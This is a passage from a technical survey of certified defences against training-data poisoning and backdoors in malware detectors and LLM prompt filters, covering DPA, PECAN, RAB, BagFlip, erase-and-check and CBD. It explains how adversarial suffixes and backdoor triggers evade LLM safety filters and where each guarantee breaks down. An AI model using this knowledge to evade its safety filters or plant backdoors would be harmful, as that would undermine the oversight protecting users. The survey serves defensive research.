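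It is unclear whether any practical malware, spam or prompt detector meets these conditions. The true boundary between malicious and benign software may not be close to any simple formula. The randomised queries would also be a problem, because adding random values to a file's features usually produces a combination that no real file has. A detector's accuracy on real files is weak evidence of its accuracy on such combinations.

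## Defences and detection with mathematical guarantees

Most defences described so far depend on the attacker behaving in a particular way, so a new attack may get past them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a result holds for every attack within a stated size limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Some certificates guarantee that poisoned training data has not changed the detector's verdict on an input. Others guarantee that a filter will flag a tampered input, or that an inspection will flag a backdoored model.

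### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limited how far each poisoned example can spread. Their method, DPA for short, works as follows:

1. Use a fixed formula to turn each training example into a number, and use the number to assign the example to one of k groups.
2. Train one model on each group, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same group always produces the same model.
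3. Run each new input through all k models and return the most common verdict.

An example's group depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds a file cannot move other files between groups. Each added or removed file therefore changes at most one model and one vote. If $n_m$ models vote malicious, $n_b$ vote benign and a tie counts as benign, a malicious verdict survives any

$$r \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_m - n_b - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

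additions or removals. For a vote of 70 to 30, the limit is 19. At worst, 19 poisoned files turn 19 votes and leave the result at 51 to 49, while a twentieth could produce a tie. Altering an existing file counts as two changes, because the original leaves one group and the new version may land in another. The same vote therefore tolerates only nine altered files.

The guarantee covers both correctly and falsely labelled poison, whether or not the poisoned files look unusual, but it covers only a small number of files. Severi and colleagues used 6,000 poisoned files among 600,000 in their 1% attack, which would put about 60 in each of 100 groups. A certificate from k models can cover at most k/2 changes. To cover 6,000 added files, an owner would need just over 12,000 models that all agreed, each trained on about 50 files. If the attacker had altered existing files instead, the owner would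 need twice as many models, each trained on about 25 files.

Smaller attacks are easier to tolerate. Tian and colleagues altered 30 files, which counts as 60 changes. An ensemble of 250 models, each trained on 2,400 files, could tolerate 60 changes if at least 186 models voted to classify the input as malicious.

Adding models helps only while each one still has enough data to learn from. Levine and Feizi tested the method on images. The last column of the table gives the number of changes after which at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly.

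| Images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Much larger guarantees are possible if the owner trusts the examples and doubts only their labels. Every model can then learn general features from the whole dataset and use labels only from its own group. On the small photographs, 1,000 models trained this way were 89% accurate, and predictions for half the images could withstand 392 changed labels. This version could protect against an insider who only changes labels, but not against the one in D'Onghia and colleagues' test, who also added the trigger to the files.

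An owner with upload records could also assign files to groups by the account that sent them. Each account would then affect only one vote, no matter how many files it contributed. An attacker could still open many accounts.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by using each example in several models, which Severi and colleagues call a modest improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, DPA and its extension are already within a constant factor of that limit when they use the most data-efficient learner available. Large improvements would have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples, rather than from better ways of dividing the data.

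### When a trigger also fools clean models

DPA guarantees that poison has not changed the verdict on a given input. If the input carries a trigger, this means that models trained on clean data would have given the triggered file the same verdict. If those models would also have called a malicious file benign, the certified verdict is wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the necessary assumption that the attacker cannot succeed by adding the trigger alone, without poisoning any training data.

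That assumption failed on malware. In *PECAN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) used Severi and colleagues' attack to poison 0.1% of EMBER with a three-feature trigger. They divided the data among 3,000 models, so each trained on about 200 files, and accepted a verdict only if the voting margin was too large for the poison to have changed the result. The system passed 33.9% of the triggered malware as benign. Since those verdicts came with valid certificates, 3,000 models trained on clean data would have passed the same files, which means the trigger was working as evasion and didn't need the poison.

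PECAN also checks whether each model's verdict would provably stay the same if someone changed any features of the input, up to a set number. For malware, the researchers used CROWN-IBP, which calculates outer limits on how far such changes could move the model's score. If those limits allow the score to cross the threshold, the model abstains. Because the limits can overestimate the movement, a model may also abstain when no such change would alter its verdict.

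Suppose $N_1$ models can prove a malicious verdict, $N_2$ can prove a benign one, and $N_3$ abstain. The malicious verdict withstands

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{N_1 - N_2 - N_3 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. Abstentions count against the verdict because the trigger might have changed those votes. If 70 models prove malicious, 10 prove benign and 20 abstain, the limit is 19, the same as for a plain vote of 70 to 30, but now it covers the trigger as well.

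The table shows the results on EMBER. The clean files are an ordinary test set without triggers. The isolation forest and the undefended detector always give a verdict.

| Defence | Triggered malware passed | Triggered malware caught | No verdict on triggered malware | Clean files classified correctly | No verdict on clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% | – |
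| Isolation forest | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% | – |
| DPA | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| CROWN-IBP on one model | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 32.3% |
| Feature partition aggregation | 0.7% | 34.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% | 23.4% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |

How much protection PECAN's 2.2% represents depends on what the owner does with files that get no verdict. If they go through as benign, about 70% of the triggered malware gets in, slightly more than with no defence. Blocking them would also block a large share of legitimate files, and sending them to a sandbox would mean sending more than half of all clean files there. When the researchers made PECAN give a verdict every time, it passed 25.5% of the triggered malware, only a little less than the isolation forest did, and classified 89% of clean files correctly.

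The proof may still hold for the 2.2% that passed. A certificate guarantees the verdict that clean training would have produced, and a detector trained on clean data also misses some malware.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition aggregation did better on this dataset. It divides the features, rather than the files, among the models, so a fixed trigger of three features can affect at most three models. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that its guarantee does not cover changed labels or added training examples. It therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who uploads new files to a public feed.

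The proofs also take a lot of computation. PECAN with CROWN-IBP works only with simple networks, and a stronger certifier took 42 minutes to check one small photograph against a hundred larger networks. PECAN could work with other kinds of models that have a suitable certifier, but the researchers tested it only on neural networks.

A defender could use PECAN alongside ordinary screening, which struggled to find such a small amount of poison. However, the defender cannot simply filter the whole dataset first, because PECAN's proof assumes that each file affects only one group of training data, and one poisoned file may change which clean files the filter removes from many groups. Screening each group separately would avoid this.

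Attackers may also benefit from making a system abstain. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes backdoors that target the certificate. A backdoored digit classifier with three-quarters of the neurons in one layer pruned still had a certified robustness of only 38% on triggered images, compared with 90.8% on clean ones. Against a malware detector, such an attack could flood the sandbox or the analysts who handle undecided files.

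### Hiding the poison in noise

Randomised smoothing can also provide a certificate. It trains many models on copies of the data with random noise added, then takes a vote of their predictions. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy copies of clean and poisoned data are similar, so the vote cannot differ much between them.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, applied this idea to backdoors. Let $\delta_i$ be the pattern added to poisoned example $i$. The guarantee holds if

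$$\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2} < R,$$

where the limit $R$ depends on the amount of noise and how one-sided the vote is. If n examples carry equally large patterns, each pattern must be smaller than $R/\sqrt{n}$. That is about $R/5.5$ for 30 poisoned files and $R/77$ for 6,000.

Like DPA, RAB does not cover triggers that also fool clean models. It guarantees that a triggered input gets the same verdict as it would if the training data had contained no trigger patterns. In the formal statement, this trigger-free dataset keeps any labels the attacker changed, so the guarantee does not cover the effect of false labels alone. RAB normally requires training many models. Weber and colleagues found an exact shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which compare an input with the most similar training examples, and tried it on a table of spam features.

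Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni published *BagFlip* a year before PECAN, which they also developed. It trains each of 1,000 models on a small random sample of the data, with some feature values changed at random. It also adds noise to the input under test, so the certificate can cover the trigger as well as the poison.

Each EMBER sample held 300 of the 600,000 files. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a sample contains no poison with probability $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, so most of the models are trained on clean data. At 1%, the probability is only 5%. Without added noise, clean models can form a correct majority only up to a poisoning rate of about 0.23%, even if every clean model gives the right answer.

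The next table gives the share of EMBER files that BagFlip, at its lower noise setting, classified correctly with a certificate. The attacker could change the poisoned training files in any way but could not add a trigger to the test file.

| Poisoning rate covered | Correct with a certificate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.2% |
| 0.05% | 76.8% |
| 0.10% | 72.4% |
| 0.15% | 62.0% |
| 0.20% | 30.4% |
| 0.25% | 0% |

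In the PECAN tests, the undefended network classified 98.4% of clean files correctly, and BagFlip was much less accurate even without poisoning. When the attacker could also change one feature of the test file, BagFlip's certificates on EMBER covered almost no poisoning. They remained useful on Contagio, another malware collection, where the researchers used random forests (ensembles of decision trees).

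BagFlip did better than RAB where they could be compared directly. It certified 96.5% of test images on the task of telling handwritten zeros from ones, against a one-pixel trigger with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, while RAB certified none. PECAN certified more of EMBER than BagFlip did, but only for very small amounts of poison. With 400 models, it can cover at most about 100 altered files, less than 0.02% of the training set.

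BagFlip's certificates also have a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates the vote from a limited number of models. The researchers set the confidence level at 99.9%. To maintain it, an owner has to train new models after a fixed number of predictions, whereas DPA and PECAN can reuse the same models indefinitely. Retraining would be a burden for a detector that checks a million files a day.

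### Removing text that an attacker may have added

A prompt filter can have a certificate without any change to its training. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, which tests shortened versions of each prompt. In its simplest form, it protects against text added at the end:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
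2. Remove the last token (a word or part of a word) and run the filter again.
3. Continue until d tokens have gone.
4. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt $P$ and an attacker adds a suffix $a$ of at most d tokens. One of the shortened versions of $P + a$ is exactly $P$, so erase-and-check must flag the longer prompt. For any collection of harmful prompts,

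$$\text{detection rate with suffixes} \ge \text{filter's detection rate on the original prompts}.$$

The owner can therefore measure the guarantee on ordinary harmful prompts, without devising attacks. When Kumar and colleagues used the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A smaller classifier they trained for the task flagged all 120 in its test set. Those are also the certified rates when any suffix within the limit is added to the prompts.

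The proof depends only on how the filter judges the prompt without the suffix, so it also holds for a backdoored filter. Such a filter may pass the harmful prompt every time the trigger follows it, but it behaves normally once the trigger is removed. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger or recognise it as odd text, which ONION must do. Kumar and colleagues present the method as a defence against evasion and do not apply it to backdoors. Around the same time, the survey *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) reported that nobody had yet extended certified text defences to backdoor attacks.

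Every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. With d = 20 there are 21 checks, so if each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, the total is at most 2.1%. The true figure may be lower because the filter will often make the same mistake on several similar versions of a prompt. To guarantee a total of at most 0.1%, each check would need a false positive rate below 0.005%. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with d = 20, the two filters wrongly flagged about 3% and 2% of safe prompts. The smaller classifier had seen shortened safe prompts in training, which probably helped.

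A trigger in the middle of a prompt requires many more checks, because the filter has to test the prompt with every possible block of up to d tokens removed. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, that is nearly 2,000 versions. If the attacker can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, the filter has to test about 167,000 versions even when d = 3. With the smaller classifier, checking for up to six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Testing only a random selection of the versions is faster but loses the guarantee.

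Erase-and-check does not cover triggers that replace words or rely on how the request is phrased, because deleting tokens does not restore the original prompt. It also does not cover harmful prompts that the filter misses even without a trigger.

The same reasoning applies to bytes added to the end of a program. Many file formats record where the program ends, so the detector could check the file once as it arrived and once with everything after that point removed. Removing the bytes one at a time would be impractical, since a 10,000-byte trigger would need 10,001 checks. If the original malware had no data after the end of the program and the detector flagged it, no amount of appended data could hide it. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of benign files, the two together would wrongly flag at most 0.2%. This guarantee would not cover triggers inside the program, or malware that the detector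 recognises only with its own appended data.

### Certified inspection of a finished model

An owner who has only a trained model can check it for backdoors with CBD, a certified detector from Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023). CBD relies on the fact that a trigger usually still works when random noise blurs it. A backdoored model therefore assigns a whole region around each triggered input to the attacker's class. If the trigger changes an input only slightly, this region extends close to the original input, and adding noise to copies of the original will push some of them into it.

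CBD takes one input that the model assigns to each of its K classes, adds random noise to each input many times, and records how often the model gives each verdict. If $p_j(x_k)$ is the share of noisy copies of input $x_k$ that the model puts in class $j$, the statistic is

$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j(x_k).$$

The researchers call $s$ the local dominant probability. A clean two-class detector might classify as benign all the noisy copies of a benign input and 4% of the noisy copies of a malicious one. The average for "benign" is then 52%, so $s$ is 0.52. If a backdoor makes the detector classify 60% of the malicious input's copies as benign, $s$ rises to 0.80.

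The owner trains clean "shadow" models on a small trusted dataset and calculates $s$ for each to determine how high a score is suspicious. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, CBD raises an alarm if the suspect model scores higher than at least 95 of them. Because shadow models have little training data, some have unusually high scores, so CBD can set aside the highest ones as outliers. If it sets aside 20, the suspect model only has to score higher than 76 of the remaining 80 to raise an alarm.

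Setting aside some of the shadow models makes detection more likely but weakens the limit on false positives. As the number of shadow models grows, the proven limit on the false positive rate approaches 5% if none are set aside and 24% if a fifth are. The proof assumes that shadow models tend to score higher than fully trained clean models, as they did in the experiments.

Let $t$ be the score that the suspect model has to beat, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $\Delta$ the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen inputs. Let $\pi$ be the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that still go to the attacker's class. CBD is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

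$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-t) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\pi)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With $\sigma = 1$ and $t = 0.7$, a trigger that survives noise 99% of the time is certain to be detected if its size is below 1.80. If it survives 90% of the time, the limit falls to 0.76, and at 70% there is no guarantee at all. The guarantee therefore favours the owner when a trigger is both reliable and hard to see, which are qualities that attackers usually want.

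Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee on backdoors with small random patterns as triggers.

| Images | Backdoors detected | Detection guaranteed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 72% | 40% | 10% |

Larger triggers were harder to certify. For the square patches of *BadNets* on traffic signs, CBD detected 75% to 90% of the backdoors, but its guarantee covered only 5% to 15%. The guarantee excludes attacks with several triggers or target classes, and CBD could not detect WaNet, whose subtle trigger varies from image to image and does not survive noise well. CBD would miss the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues for a similar reason, since almost any change to a digital signature makes it invalid. The guarantee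 is therefore compatible with their proof that some backdoors are undetectable.

CBD was tested only on images, so it is uncertain how well it would work on malware or traffic detectors. The poisoning rates in the main tests ranged from 7.8% to 15.3%, far above the 0.01% to 1% that worked against many malware detectors. Random noise may also suit file features less well than images. When Xiang and colleagues added 4,400 images to one class of 3,000, the scores of clean models hardly changed, which is encouraging for detectors with far more benign than malicious examples.

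### Attacks outside the limits

The certificates measure attacks in different units, and each has its own exclusions.

| Method | Guaranteed result | How it measures the attack | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Same verdict as after clean training | Training files added or removed | Triggers that also fool clean models |
| PECAN | Same verdict as after clean training, without the trigger | Training files added or removed, and features changed in the input | Larger triggers, and inputs that get no verdict |
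| RAB | Same verdict as if the training data had no trigger patterns | Combined size of the patterns | Triggers that also fool clean models, and false labels alone |
| BagFlip | Same verdict as after clean training, with 99.9% confidence | Training files altered, and features changed in each file | Added or removed training files |
| Erase-and-check | Flags the input | Tokens added | Replaced words, and prompts the filter already misses |
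| CBD | Flags the model | Size of the trigger and its resistance to noise | Several triggers or target classes, and fragile triggers |

A certificate covers changes only up to a set size, measured in a particular way, and an attacker does not have to stay within that limit. PECAN's malware test allowed a trigger of three features, while Severi and colleagues' most successful triggers used eight or more. A small edit to an Android app's code can also change more features than a certificate allows. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that a certificate may fail against changes measured in a different way, and that such certificates do not cover semantic triggers, which are part of an input's meaning rather than a small pattern added to it.

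The owner also doesn't know how many poisoned files the training data contains. A certificate for 19 files applies only if the attacker added 19 or fewer, and the owner can't tell from the vote whether the attacker added more. Limiting how many files each contributor can supply would make the certificate more useful, because the owner could work out how many dishonest accounts it covers.

Retraining a detector on new data creates another problem, because the limit on poisoned files applies to the whole training set, not to each update. An attacker who adds one file a week would exceed a 19-file limit in the twentieth week unless the owner had discarded older data. The attacker can also watch how each new version behaves and choose the next files accordingly. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies continuously learning models against an attacker who adapts the poison as training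 proceeds.
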